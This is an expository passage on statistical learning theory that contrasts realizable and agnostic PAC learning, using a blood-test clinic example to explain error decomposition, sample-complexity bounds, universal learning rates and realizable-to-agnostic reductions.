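# Realizability in learning theory, and what changes when no classifier or human-AI team can be error-free

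## What does it mean for a hypothesis class to be realizable?

In statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines generalize from examples, a hypothesis class is a set of prediction rules from which a learner picks one. The class is realizable for a task when at least one of its rules makes no errors on that task. Many of the field's guarantees, including the founding ones from the 1980s, assume realizability. The assumption is a poor fit for tasks such as medical diagnosis, where the evidence is often incomplete and the people who label the examples make mistakes. It is also a poor fit when a person and a model share the decisions, because both make errors.

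The usual setting is supervised classification. A learner receives a training sample of m examples, each an input x with a label y of 0 or 1, and produces a rule h that assigns a label to any input. An unknown probability distribution D generates the examples independently of one another, and also generates the new cases to which the rule is later applied. The error of the rule, written L(h), is the probability that h mislabels a new case.

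Suppose a clinic screens for a disease with a blood test, and patients' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The hypothesis class H consists of all threshold rules, which predict disease for any score at or above a cutoff. The rule h₆₀, for example, has a cutoff of 60. If everyone who scores at least 60 has the disease and nobody else does, then h₆₀ has an error of L(h₆₀) = 0, while h₆₅ misses the patients between 60 and 65 and has an error of 5 percent. L* is the smallest error that any rule in H reaches. Here L* = 0, so H is realizable.

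Whether a class is realizable depends on the distribution as well as on the rules. Suppose the disease only produces scores between 60 and 90, and a harmless condition causes any higher score. No threshold classifies every score correctly. But at a clinic whose patients never score above 90, h₆₀ makes no mistakes, so the class is realizable there. Stefanus (2018), in *Foundations for Machine Learning*, therefore states the assumption jointly for the class, the distribution and the labelling function f, which gives each input its correct label. Ben David's (2024) lecture slides use a simpler and slightly stricter version that requires f to be in H.

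### The PAC criterion

A finite sample will almost never determine the cutoff of 60 exactly. An unlucky sample might contain nobody with a score near 60, or no diseased patients at all. The standard definition of successful learning therefore allows the learned rule some error, ε, and allows the algorithm to exceed that error with some probability, δ. A class H is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some algorithm and some sample-size function m(ε, δ) satisfy the following condition: for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution over the inputs and every labelling function f in H, the algorithm, given at least m(ε, δ) examples, returns a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

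In "probably approximately correct", ε is the error rate that "approximately" allows, and δ is the chance of failure that "probably" allows. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, a learner at the clinic must choose a cutoff between 58 and 62 for at least 95 percent of the training samples it might receive. The learner doesn't need any information about how the scores are distributed, but the guarantee depends on the assumption that some threshold is perfect.

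The most direct learning method is empirical risk minimization (ERM): choose the rule with the fewest errors on the training sample. Suppose five patients score 35, 48, 57, 66 and 81, and only the last two have the disease. Every cutoff above 57 and up to 66 fits all five labels. Learning theorists call the set of rules that agree with every label seen so far the version space, and ERM returns one of its members, perhaps h₆₂, whose error on new patients is 2 percent. If a sixth patient scores 72 and is healthy, no cutoff fits all six labels and the version space is empty, which could not happen in a realizable task. ERM can still return a rule, but more than one cutoff ties for the fewest errors. Cutoffs of 62 and 75, for example, each make one mistake on the sample.

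How far a good fit on the sample can be trusted depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules can label a single score as diseased or healthy, but they cannot label the lower of two scores diseased and the higher one healthy, so d = 1. Interval rules, which predict disease between a lower and an upper cutoff, can produce all four labellings of two scores but cannot label three scores diseased, healthy, diseased in that order, so d = 2. Haussler's *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* gives d = n + 1 for linear threshold rules on n yes-or-no inputs. For neural networks of a fixed architecture, it gives an upper bound on d slightly above the number of adjustable weights.

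Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues tied PAC learnability to the VC dimension, d, in the 1980s. If the target function f belongs to the hypothesis class H and d is finite, then any ERM learner meets the PAC criterion once it has enough examples. The number of examples that suffices grows as d increases and as ε and δ shrink.

### From Valiant's target to agnostic learning

The error-free rule entered the theory with Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant wanted to know which programs a machine could learn in a feasible (polynomial) number of steps without anyone writing them. The program to be learned came from a known class, typically Boolean formulas of a restricted form, so an error-free hypothesis existed by construction. Unlike the modern definition, his used a single adjustable number for both ε and δ, though he noted that two would be more precise. It also allowed the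 learned program to miss a few positive cases but never to give a false alarm. A learner at the clinic could meet this requirement by setting the cutoff at the lowest score among the diseased patients in its sample.

Valiant's learner used a supply of typical positive examples and an "oracle" that always told it correctly whether a given case was an instance of the concept. He remarked that a human expert might play the oracle's part in a real system.

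Researchers who worked with real data objected that well-defined target concepts and noise-free training data are unrealistic. Haussler reports this objection in his overview and agrees with it. He defends the model only for its negative results, which still hold because a class that is computationally hard to learn from clean data is at least as hard to learn from messy data. The positive results do not carry over in the same way, so he turned to statistical decision theory to repair them.

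*Decision Theoretic Generalizations of the PAC Learning Model* (Haussler, 1990; fuller journal version, 1992) replaced the target function with a joint distribution over inputs and labels, so that the same input may have different labels on different occasions. A learner could no longer expect to drive its error towards zero, but it could still try to do nearly as well as the best rule in H.

The name came from Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, who had presented a first version in 1992. They chose "agnostic", from a root meaning "not known", because the designer of the algorithm gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. In its present form the criterion reads as follows. For every distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, the learner must, given enough examples, return with probability at least 1 − δ a rule h such that

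L(h) ≤ L* + ε.

When L* = 0, this is the PAC criterion again. When L* is 10 percent and ε is 2 percent, a rule that errs on 12 percent of new cases counts as a success. Here ε measures excess error, which is how far a rule's error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class. The criterion does not limit the best rule's own error rate.

Kearns and colleagues also separated two uses of H. One set of rules, which they named the touchstone class, provides the standard of comparison, and the learner may pick its rule from another, usually larger, set. The larger set can make the search for a good rule easier without changing the standard.

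In what Kearns and colleagues called the agnostic PAC model, some function determined every label, but the learner knew nothing about what kind of function it was. "Agnostic" now has a broader standard meaning, which Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2024) use in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*. In realizable learning, some h in H labels the examples, while in agnostic learning the examples may come from any distribution over inputs and labels, whether or not a function determines the labels.

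### Why the best rule in a class errs

In the earlier clinic example, the disease produces scores from 60 to 90 and a harmless condition produces the rest. Patients' scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100. A cutoff of 60 raises a false alarm for everyone above 90, a tenth of the patients. Moving the cutoff up or down only adds errors, so L* = 10 percent. The score determines the condition in every case, so an interval rule that flags scores from 60 to 90 would make no errors. The 10 percent error arises because the class of cutoff rules is too simple to include that rule.

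At a different clinic, the scores of sick and healthy patients overlap. Of the 40 percent of patients who score 60 or more, 90 percent have the disease; of those who score below 60, 5 percent do. A rule that uses only the score can't distinguish a healthy patient at 70 from a sick one at 70, so the best rule predicts the more probable label at each score. If p(x) is the probability of disease given score x, this prediction is wrong with probability min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). The average of this probability over all patients is the Bayes error, the lowest error that any rule can reach from the given inputs. Here it is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. The Bayes-optimal rule is h₆₀, so L* is also 7 percent, and a richer class of rules would not lower it.

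Kearns and Schapire's *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts* gives weather prediction as an example of the same situation, where the measured variables are too few or too coarse to determine the outcome. More informative inputs would reduce the unavoidable error. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) describes a radiologist who can consult the patient's medical records while the model sees only the X-ray. The model's error cannot fall below the Bayes error of the X-ray alone, but this limit does not apply to the radiologist.

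Wrong labels are the remaining cause. Go back to the clinic with the sharp cutoff at 60, and let a careless clerk flip 8 percent of the labels at random. Measured against the records, h₆₀ now has an error of 8 percent, although it is never wrong about a patient. More generally, suppose a rule is truly wrong with probability e and the clerk flips each label with probability η. The rule disagrees with the record either when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label is flipped, which gives

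e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

As long as η is below one half, this number rises with e, so random flips don't change the ranking of the rules. The best rule on the records is therefore also the best rule on the patients.

Systematic mistakes are a worse problem, and they may not show up in L*. If the doctor who supplies the labels consistently labels patients between 60 and 70 as healthy, then h₇₀ fits the records perfectly. The class is realizable for the recorded labels, and ERM will approach h₇₀ as the sample grows, but h₇₀ wrongly classifies a tenth of all patients as healthy. A hypothesis is error-free only relative to the source of the labels, which matters a good deal when that source is a fallible person instead of Valiant's oracle.

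These causes can be hard to tell apart using data alone. The abstract of the tutorial *Agnostic Learning* notes that learning without assumptions about the true function can also be seen as learning under arbitrary, even adversarial, label noise. For example, the records of the clinic with the harmless high scores are identical to those of a clinic where a cutoff at 60 is perfect but a clerk has flipped every label above 90. The two explanations call for different remedies, and choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the sample, about either the disease or the clerk.

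### Three parts of a learned rule's error

A real learner has to cope with several of these troubles together and with a limited sample besides. If ĥ is the rule that it ends up with, its error splits exactly into three terms:

L(ĥ) = Bayes error + (L* − Bayes error) + (L(ĥ) − L*).

The middle term is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the search to H. The last term is the estimation error, which comes from working with a finite sample and equals the excess error in the agnostic criterion. Some authors include the Bayes error in the approximation error and speak of two terms. This is harmless when the labels are a function of the inputs, but misleading otherwise.

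Suppose a clinic combines the earlier difficulties. The disease affects 5 percent of patients below 60, 90 percent of those between 60 and 90, and 20 percent of those above 90. These groups make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of all patients. The Bayes-optimal rule predicts disease only between 60 and 90, and its error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.08. The best threshold is still 60, but it treats everyone above 90 as ill and is wrong about 80 percent of them, which raises the error to 14 percent. If ERM picks a cutoff of 65 from the training sample, the learned rule errs on 90 percent of patients between 60 and 65, where h₆₀ errs on 10 percent. These patients are 5 percent of the total, so the error rises by another 4 points. The resulting 18 percent error consists of 8 points of Bayes error, 6 of approximation error and 4 of estimation error.

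More examples reduce only the last 4 points. Interval rules would remove the 6 points of approximation error, and a second blood test might reduce the 8 points. Charusaie and colleagues suggest several reasons why people and models fail on different cases. Three of them closely match these error terms: a model may have limited expressive power, it may have had too little training data, and a human may have side information that the model lacks.

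If some function determines the labels, the class of all possible rules must contain it, so using that class as H guarantees realizability and removes the approximation error. But Haussler explains that when every subset of the inputs is a hypothesis, finding a rule that fits the sample is trivial, and a learner needs a number of examples proportional to the size of the input space before a good fit indicates low error on new inputs. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz, in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, treats the split as a tradeoff between bias and complexity. A larger class may lower L*, but it makes it harder to get near L*. Even the class of all rules would not make the problem realizable at the clinic with overlapping scores, where the best rule still errs on 7 percent of patients.

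### One word for three assumptions

Papers use "realizable" for at least three conditions. The strictest, defined above, is that some rule in the class is error-free (L* = 0). Hopkins and colleagues use the word this way, as do most papers in PAC theory.

A weaker condition is that the class contains the Bayes-optimal rule. The approximation error is then zero, but L* equals the Bayes error and may be large. Charusaie and colleagues call this condition "realizability" in a result about models that can hand cases over to a human expert. They show that training the model first and then the hand-over rule can have a better guarantee than training both jointly when many cases lack the expert's opinion and the optimal classifier lies in H. The result would have little point under the strict definition, because handing cases over cannot improve on a classifier that is never wrong.

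An error-free rule is Bayes-optimal, so the strict condition implies the weaker one. The converse fails at the clinic with overlapping scores, where h₆₀ is the best possible rule but still errs on 7 percent of patients. The table compares the clinics, with thresholds as the hypothesis class for each.

| Clinic | Bayes error | L* | Error-free rule in the class? | Bayes-optimal rule in the class? |
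|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cutoff at 60 | 0% | 0% | yes | yes |
| Disease only from 60 to 90 | 0% | 10% | no | no |
| Overlapping scores | 7% | 7% | no | yes |
| Sharp cutoff, 8% of labels flipped (judged by the records) | 8% | 8% | no | yes |
| Overlap together with harmless high scores | 8% | 14% | no | no |

The remaining usage comes from statistics and concerns probabilities instead of labels. The hypotheses are probability models, and the condition is that one of them is the true distribution. A set without the true distribution is called misspecified. For example, the family of models in which the chance of disease is 90 percent above some cutoff and 5 percent below it contains the true distribution for the clinic with overlapping scores. A family that used 80 and 10 percent instead would be misspecified. Its model with the cutoff at 60 would still give a Bayes-optimal rule, because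 disease is the more probable label under that model at exactly the scores where it is under the true distribution.

Kearns and colleagues draw a related distinction between ways of scoring a learner's output. If the score counts wrong labels, the best rule is the Bayes-optimal decision, which can differ greatly from the underlying probabilities. If the score is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, minimizing it moves the learner towards the probabilities themselves.

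An error-free rule does not guarantee a correct probability model either. At the clinic with the sharp cutoff, h₆₀ makes no errors, but the family with 90 and 5 percent is misspecified at every cutoff because the true chances are 100 percent and zero. So before applying a theorem to a problem described as realizable, one needs to know whether the hypotheses are rules or probability models and, if they are rules, whether the best one makes no errors or only as few as any rule could.

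## How many more examples are needed when the best hypothesis errs?

When the hypothesis class contains an error-free rule, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. When even the best rule has some error L*, ε is the error permitted beyond L*, and the number grows in proportion to 1/ε² once ε is small compared with L*. With ε = 0.01, the standard bound can be more than two hundred times larger when the best rule errs than when it doesn't. The reason is easiest to see for finite classes, where both bounds can be proved with a few lines of probability theory.

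### Elimination with an error-free rule

Suppose that H contains |H| rules, that one of them is error-free, and that ERM returns some rule that fits all n training examples. The learner fails if this rule has an error above ε. Call any rule with such an error bad. A bad rule mislabels a random example with probability greater than ε, so it fits one example with probability at most 1 − ε, and all n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability that at least one bad rule survives is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), and H contains fewer than |H| bad rules, so

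P(some bad rule survives) ≤ |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ |H|e^(−εn).

The last expression is at most δ as soon as

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 991 examples are enough. The size of the class and the confidence level have little effect on this number because both enter through logarithms. A million rules would require 1,682 examples, and raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent with 1,000 rules would require 1,382. Halving ε, however, doubles the number of examples.

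A single mistake is conclusive evidence against a rule, so the argument doesn't require comparing one rule with another. A rule with an error of 1 percent makes one mistake in every hundred examples on average.

### Why comparing error rates costs more

Suppose the best rule errs on 10 percent of cases. In a sample of 991 examples it makes about 99 mistakes, so the learner can't discard a rule for making one. It has to estimate each rule's error rate and choose the rule with the lowest estimate, but the estimates vary from sample to sample. If a rule's true error is p, its observed error rate on n examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.95 percentage points for p = 0.1 and n = 991. That is about as large as the one-point differences the learner is trying to detect. With a thousand rules, some inferior ones will look several standard deviations better than they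 are. Because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n, the learner needs a hundred times as many examples to make it ten times smaller.

Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a bound. Write L̂(h) for the error rate of rule h on the sample. For any fixed rule and any t > 0,

P(|L̂(h) − L(h)| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Set t = ε/2 and apply the union bound again. Except with probability at most 2|H|e^(−nε²/2), every rule's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error. If h* is the best rule in H and ĥ is the rule that ERM picks, it follows that

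L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ L̂(h*) + ε/2 ≤ L(h*) + ε.

The middle step holds because ERM picks the rule with the lowest error rate on the sample. The probability of failure is at most δ when

n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

With the same values as before, this comes to about 212,000 examples, or 214 times the earlier figure.

Part of this gap is an artefact of the method, since Hoeffding's inequality allows for mistakes that vary as much as the tosses of a fair coin, whatever the value of L*. But no learner can avoid the factor 1/ε² in general. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, use a standard lemma about biased coins that makes this clear. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either ½ − γ or ½ + γ, each being equally likely beforehand. For small γ and δ, anyone who has to say which it is after n tosses will be wrong with probability greater than δ if

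n < (1/(8γ²)) ln(1/(8δ)).

Learning can be as hard as telling which way a slightly biased coin leans. Suppose that all patients have the same score, that either 49.5 or 50.5 percent of them have the disease, and that the class contains only two rules, one that always predicts disease and one that never does. Picking the wrong rule adds one percentage point of error. To pick the right one 99 percent of the time, any learner needs more than 12,600 patients, whereas one patient would be enough if the score determined the disease.

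### How the cost depends on L*

In the coin example L* is almost 50 percent, the noisiest case for a task with two labels. The measured error rate of a rule that seldom errs varies less from sample to sample. For small L*, its standard deviation is about √(L*/n), which is only 0.3 percentage points at L* = 1 percent and n = 991. The number of examples needed should therefore rise gradually with L* instead of jumping as soon as L* exceeds zero.

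Lower bounds that go back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi in the 1990s have this gradual form. They concern classes of VC dimension d, which may be infinite. For any learner and almost any L*, some such class and distribution exist for which, with probability at least δ, the excess error is at least a constant times

√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

When L* = 0, only the second term remains, and the error falls in proportion to 1/n. When L* is well above zero, the first term dominates and the excess error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

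In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy constructed the first learner known to match this expression at every L*, up to a constant factor (*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*). The learner does not need L* or δ as input.

Holding δ fixed, dropping constants and solving for n gives n ≈ d(L*/ε² + 1/ε). The table uses d = 10.

| L* | n for ε = 0.01 | n for ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
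| 0.01 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 42,000 |
| 0.3 | 31,000 | 122,000 |

The two terms are equal when L* = ε, and the term containing L* is larger when L* exceeds ε. If the best rule errs on one case in a thousand, the class isn't realizable, but reaching an excess error of 1 percent takes only a tenth more examples than it would with a perfect rule. If L* = 0.1, it takes eleven times as many as with a perfect rule, and halving ε almost quadruples the number needed.

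A learner needs far fewer examples if its error only has to be within a factor of two of the best rule's. Setting ε = L* in the formula then gives 2d/L*. With d = 10 and L* = 10 percent, this is 200 examples for a total error of 20 percent, while a total error of 11 percent takes 11,000. Most of the additional examples are needed to remove the last few percentage points of error above L*. These counts are for examples drawn at random; a learner that chooses which cases to have labelled sometimes needs fewer labels.

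### Closing the logarithmic gaps

ERM comes close to the optimal rates but doesn't always reach them. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) reviews earlier results. In the realizable case, the error of ERM is of order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. A proper learner, which must return a rule from H, cannot avoid the factor ln(n/d). Hanneke, building on work by Simon, removed it with an improper learner, which may return a rule from outside H. A majority vote among three ERM classifiers also achieves the optimal rate. When L* is instead a fixed number well above zero, ERM is optimal up to constants.

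Between these extremes, the main term for ERM contains an extra factor of √ln(1/L*). The factor is modest, about 1.5 at L* = 10 percent and 2.1 at 1 percent, but Hanneke and colleagues proved that every proper learner is subject to it on some problems. Their construction has roughly d/L* inputs, all with the true label 1, and a class in which each rule mislabels exactly d of them. An improper learner could answer 1 everywhere and never err, but a proper learner must choose a rule from the class and so get d inputs wrong. Its best choice is the rule that mislabels the d rarest inputs, but some inputs look rarer in a finite sample than they are, so it may choose a worse rule.

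Their own algorithm, DisagreeingExperts, is improper and avoids the factor for most values of L*. It looks for two nearly optimal rules that often disagree. Suppose each errs on 10 percent of cases and they disagree on 4 percent. Exactly one rule is wrong whenever they disagree, which accounts for 4 of their combined 20 points of error. The other 16 points come from cases that both get wrong, and since each such case counts twice, these are 8 percent of the total. The rules' error on the 96 percent of cases where they agree is therefore 8/96, or 8.3 percent, so these cases are easier than the whole. The algorithm repeats the step on these cases until ERM's extra factor no longer matters there, and trains a separate rule for the cases where the two disagree. The many rounds multiply the second term of the bound by ln⁵(n/d). This factor is almost 16,000 when n is a thousand times d, so the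 bound is far from optimal when L* is very small.

Mathiasen and colleagues removed this remaining factor differently, starting with a leave-one-out test. The learner sees the labels of all but one of n inputs and predicts the hidden label. Each possible labelling of the n inputs can be drawn as a corner of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two labellings that differ at a single input. The visible labels leave two possible corners, joined by an edge, and the prediction selects one of them. A prediction method therefore puts an arrow on every edge, pointing to the labelling it predicts. If the learner takes the test once for each input, the number of mistakes equals the number of arrows that leave the corner of the true labelling.

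For three scores in ascending order, threshold rules can produce four of the eight labellings. These are 000, 001, 011 and 111, which form a path with three edges. If all the arrows point the same way along it, at most one arrow leaves each labelling, so the learner makes at most one mistake in three tests. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that a similar arrangement exists for any class in the realizable case, with at most d arrows leaving any labelling the class can produce.

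Without an error-free rule, the true labelling may be any corner of the cube, so every edge needs an arrow. Let ρ be the smallest number of mistakes that any rule in H makes on a given labelling. Mathiasen and colleagues prove that some arrangement has at most

ρ + 120√(dρ) + 7202d

arrows leaving each corner. Dividing by n gives the lowest error rate of any rule on the sample plus two terms of the required form. It is essential that ρ has a coefficient of one. An earlier arrangement by Long had a coefficient of 15, which at L* = 10 percent would allow an error rate of 150 percent and so guarantee nothing.

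The new arrangement starts with a random subset of the inputs that excludes the input where the edge's two corners differ, and with the rule in H that best fits the labels in that subset. The two corners have identical labels on the subset, so the same rule is used for both. At the excluded input, the rule agrees with exactly one of them. Averaging over random subsets gives each corner a weight that reflects how often the rule disagrees with it, and the two weights on an edge add up to one. A form of Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, then converts the weights into arrows.

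A bound on leave-one-out mistakes controls a learner's average performance, but the probability that an unlucky sample produces a poor rule can still exceed δ. Mathiasen and colleagues therefore average the predictions of rules trained on successively longer initial portions of the sample. The average is a score that the learner must still convert into a label. A majority vote could double the error, which would not worsen the rate when L* = 0 but would otherwise add another L* to the error. They instead set aside about a third of the sample and use it to choose a cutoff for the score.

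The theorem describes how the number of examples needed scales, but it is of no use for planning a study. Its constant is 7 × 10⁸, or 2 × 10⁸ in a slightly different version. Even with the smaller constant and L* = 0, a class with d = 10 would need more than three billion examples before the bound at δ = 0.05 fell below 100 percent error. The proof also involves choosing the first suitable arrangement from a list of all possible ones, on a cube whose number of corners doubles with every additional example. The counts in the table above are likewise useful only for comparison with one another.

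### When the class is wrong but the labels are clean

The bounds so far depend on the size of L* but not on its cause. A class that is too simple and a clerk who flips labels at random may produce the same L* but sometimes require different numbers of examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study tasks in which some function determines every label but need not belong to H. They find that the number of examples needed depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree.

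If K is finite, on the order of K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough, with d and δ held fixed and logarithmic factors ignored. For some classes no learner can do better. The dependence on ε is then the same as in the realizable case, even though no rule in the class is error-free. This is possible because a function determines the labels, so an input always has the same label. The learner can memorize the labels it has seen and use a form of ERM for the other inputs.

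Suppose a clinic rounds its scores to whole numbers from 0 to 100. Two cutoffs can disagree on at most 101 scores, and the cube root of 101 is less than 5. With ε = 0.01 and constants dropped, about 500 examples are needed, compared with 10,000 when labels are as noisy as in the coin example. A clerk who flips labels at random would remove this advantage, because two patients with the same score could then have different recorded labels.

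If K is infinite, as it is for cutoffs on a continuous scale, the factor 1/ε² returns even for clean labels. A lower-bound argument by Ben-David and colleagues for classes of finite diameter helps explain why memorization becomes less useful as K grows. They spread a small probability over many rare inputs and fix each input's label in advance by tossing a slightly biased coin. A learner that has not seen most of these inputs must infer the direction of the bias from the few it has seen, much as it would with random labels. Ben-David and colleagues motivate their model with detailed medical scans, which may contain enough information to determine whether an abnormality is present. But two neural networks can disagree on an enormous number of possible scans, so a finite diameter is unlikely to save many examples in that application.

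### Rates for one fixed distribution

PAC bounds hold for all distributions at once, so at each sample size they describe the worst distribution for that size. In the coin example, the hardest bias is just too small for the sample to detect, so it shrinks as n grows. A clinic, however, faces one distribution, which stays the same while it collects data. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet et al., 2020) notes that PAC theory can bound only the upper envelope of the learning curves, the graphs of error against sample size. The paper instead studies how fast the error can fall on every distribution when the constants in the rate may depend on the distribution.

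Suppose the class H is finite, and let g be the gap between the error of the best rule and that of the next best, leaving out any ties for first place. ERM picks an inferior rule only if some rule's error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by at least g/2. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that the probability of this is at most 2|H|e^(−g²n/2) for n examples, so the expected excess error is also at most that. For 1,000 rules and a gap of two percentage points, the bound is 9 percent at 50,000 examples and about four in a million at 100,000. The bound falls exponentially with n, much faster than 1/√n. A PAC bound can't use this faster rate because it must hold for every distribution, and g may be arbitrarily small.

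Bousquet and co-authors found three possible rates in the realizable case. Hanneke and Moran, two of those co-authors, extended the theory to all distributions and found four. The table compares the best achievable rates for different kinds of class.

| Kind of class | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, with at least three rules | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, without an infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)), just short of exponential |
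| With an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)), just faster than 1/√n |
| With an infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

A Littlestone tree is a branching series of inputs in which each label determines the next input. For each finite path down the tree, some rule in the class must agree with all the labels on it. Cutoffs on a continuous scale permit an infinite tree, which starts at 50, moves to 25 or 75 according to the label, and keeps halving the interval. If the scores and cutoffs are whole numbers from 1 upwards, the tree cannot be infinite, because once a score has the label 1, only finitely many cutoffs remain. In a VCL tree, the first level has a single input, the next has groups of two, then three, and so on, and the class must be able to label each group in every possible way. A class of finite VC dimension cannot do this for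 ever-larger groups, so its best agnostic rate is no slower than the one in the third row.

The same structures separate the rows in both columns. For cutoffs on a continuous scale, the rate is 1/n when some rule is error-free and slightly better than 1/√n when none is. Hanneke and Moran prove that the excess error can eventually fall below any fixed multiple of 1/√n, but that no single faster rate holds for every distribution. Some classes do better here than in PAC theory. The class of all non-decreasing yes-or-no functions of several whole-number inputs has infinite VC dimension and is therefore not PAC learnable, but its agnostic rate is almost exponential because it has no infinite Littlestone tree.

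The two entries in the first row are equal, but their constants differ greatly. When one rule is error-free, a rule that is worse by at least g makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most e^(−gn), so the exponent contains g instead of the agnostic case's g²/2. For 1,000 rules and a gap of two percentage points, fewer than 500 examples bring the bound down to 9 percent, compared with 50,000 in the agnostic case.

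Hanneke and Moran also show that not every imperfect class leads to slow rates. If some rule outside H has a lower error than any rule in H can approach, they regard the distribution as comparatively easy. Some improper learners approach the Bayes error on any distribution, so their error will eventually fall below L*, making their excess error negative. This happens at the clinic where only scores from 60 to 90 indicate disease, because no cutoff has an error below 10 percent but a flexible learner can approach zero. At the clinic with overlapping scores, the best cutoff is already Bayes-optimal, and the learner still has to distinguish it from nearby cutoffs using noisy labels.

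The clinic cannot use these rates to calculate how many patients to recruit, because the constants depend on the distribution it is trying to learn about. To fix a sample size in advance without knowing that distribution, it has to use a PAC bound, even though its task may be much easier than the worst case the bound covers.

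## Does what is learnable with a perfect hypothesis stay learnable without one?

For yes-or-no labels, every hypothesis class that is learnable when some rule is error-free remains learnable when none is. The learner needs more examples, but still only finitely many. But if widely held conjectures in complexity theory and cryptography are true, some classes that a computer can learn quickly from perfect data become intractable as soon as the best rule makes a few mistakes.

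Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Blumer and colleagues, and Haussler originally proved the first claim indirectly, by showing that realizable and agnostic learnability are each equivalent to uniform convergence. Uniform convergence means that a large enough sample gives a good estimate of every rule's error at once. Their proof does not show how one kind of learnability leads to the other, and it fails in settings where classes are learnable without uniform convergence.

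### Turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one

Hopkins and colleagues found a direct construction that works with any realizable learner:

1. Draw a set of unlabelled inputs and a separate set of labelled examples.
2. List every labelling that some rule in H could give to the unlabelled inputs. Run the realizable learner on each labelling and collect the rules it returns.
3. Choose the collected rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled examples.

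Suppose the unlabelled scores at the clinic with a single test score are 35, 48, 57, 66 and 81. Cutoff rules can label them in six ways, since the cutoff may lie below all five, above all five or in one of the four gaps. The realizable learner might return cutoffs of 20, 40, 52, 62, 73 and 90. The third step, which compares these six candidates, is the first to use the patients' true conditions.

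With enough unlabelled inputs, one of the candidates must lie close to the best rule in the class, h\*. The realizable learner's guarantee covers every rule in H, including h\*. If h\* supplied the labels, the learner would return, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, a rule h′ that disagrees with h\* on at most ε/2 of new cases. Nobody knows which labelling h\* would give, but it is on the list, so h′ is among the candidates. Whenever h′ mislabels a case, either h\* mislabels it too or the two rules disagree, and therefore

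L(h′) ≤ L(h\*) + P(h′ ≠ h\*) ≤ L\* + ε/2.

The third step is ERM on a finite set of rules. It adds at most another ε/2 if there are enough labelled examples, by the Hoeffding argument in the previous section.

For cutoff rules with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, 439 unlabelled scores are enough for the first guarantee, because some will almost certainly fall very close to the best cutoff on either side. Cutoff rules can label these scores in 440 ways, which gives 440 candidates. Choosing among them takes about 209,000 labelled examples by Hoeffding's inequality, so almost all the extra data needed when no rule is perfect is used to compare candidates.

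A batch of unlabelled inputs may leave some rules in H without a close candidate. This does no harm because the distribution determines h\* before the learner draws the batch, so h\* is unlikely to be one of those rules. Hopkins and colleagues call the collection of candidates a non-uniform cover and show that covering every rule at once would take more inputs.

The construction also works where uniform convergence fails. Suppose scores are spread evenly over a continuous range, and H contains one rule that flags everyone and all the rules that flag only a finite list of exact scores. A new patient's score is almost never on a finite list, so a realizable learner needs only one labelled example to decide whether to flag everyone or nobody. If everyone is ill, ERM can instead return the rule that flags only the scores in the sample, which fits the data perfectly but misses almost every new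 patient. The realizable learner returns only "everyone" or "nobody", so the third step has just two candidates to compare.

### Where the equivalence holds and where it breaks

Replacing the third step with another method for finite sets of rules can give the learner other useful properties. Hopkins and colleagues obtain learners this way whose output changes little when the training data change slightly, and learners that tolerate a small fraction of deliberately false examples. Privacy carries over only in a weaker form, in which the learner may use some public unlabelled data.

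The equivalence can fail when labels are real numbers. For example, a class could encode each rule's identity in the distant decimal places of its labels. One exact label would then identify the rule, making the class easy to learn from perfect data however complicated its rules are, but the slightest noise would erase the encoding. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of loss functions, such encodings are essentially the only obstacle to the equivalence.

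A very large set of discrete labels, such as all the words that might come next in a text, causes a different difficulty, because the second step may produce infinitely many candidates. Learnability itself survives, but two measures of the class now determine the sample size. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, proved that, up to logarithmic factors, a learner needs at most

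Nat/ε² + DS^1.5/ε

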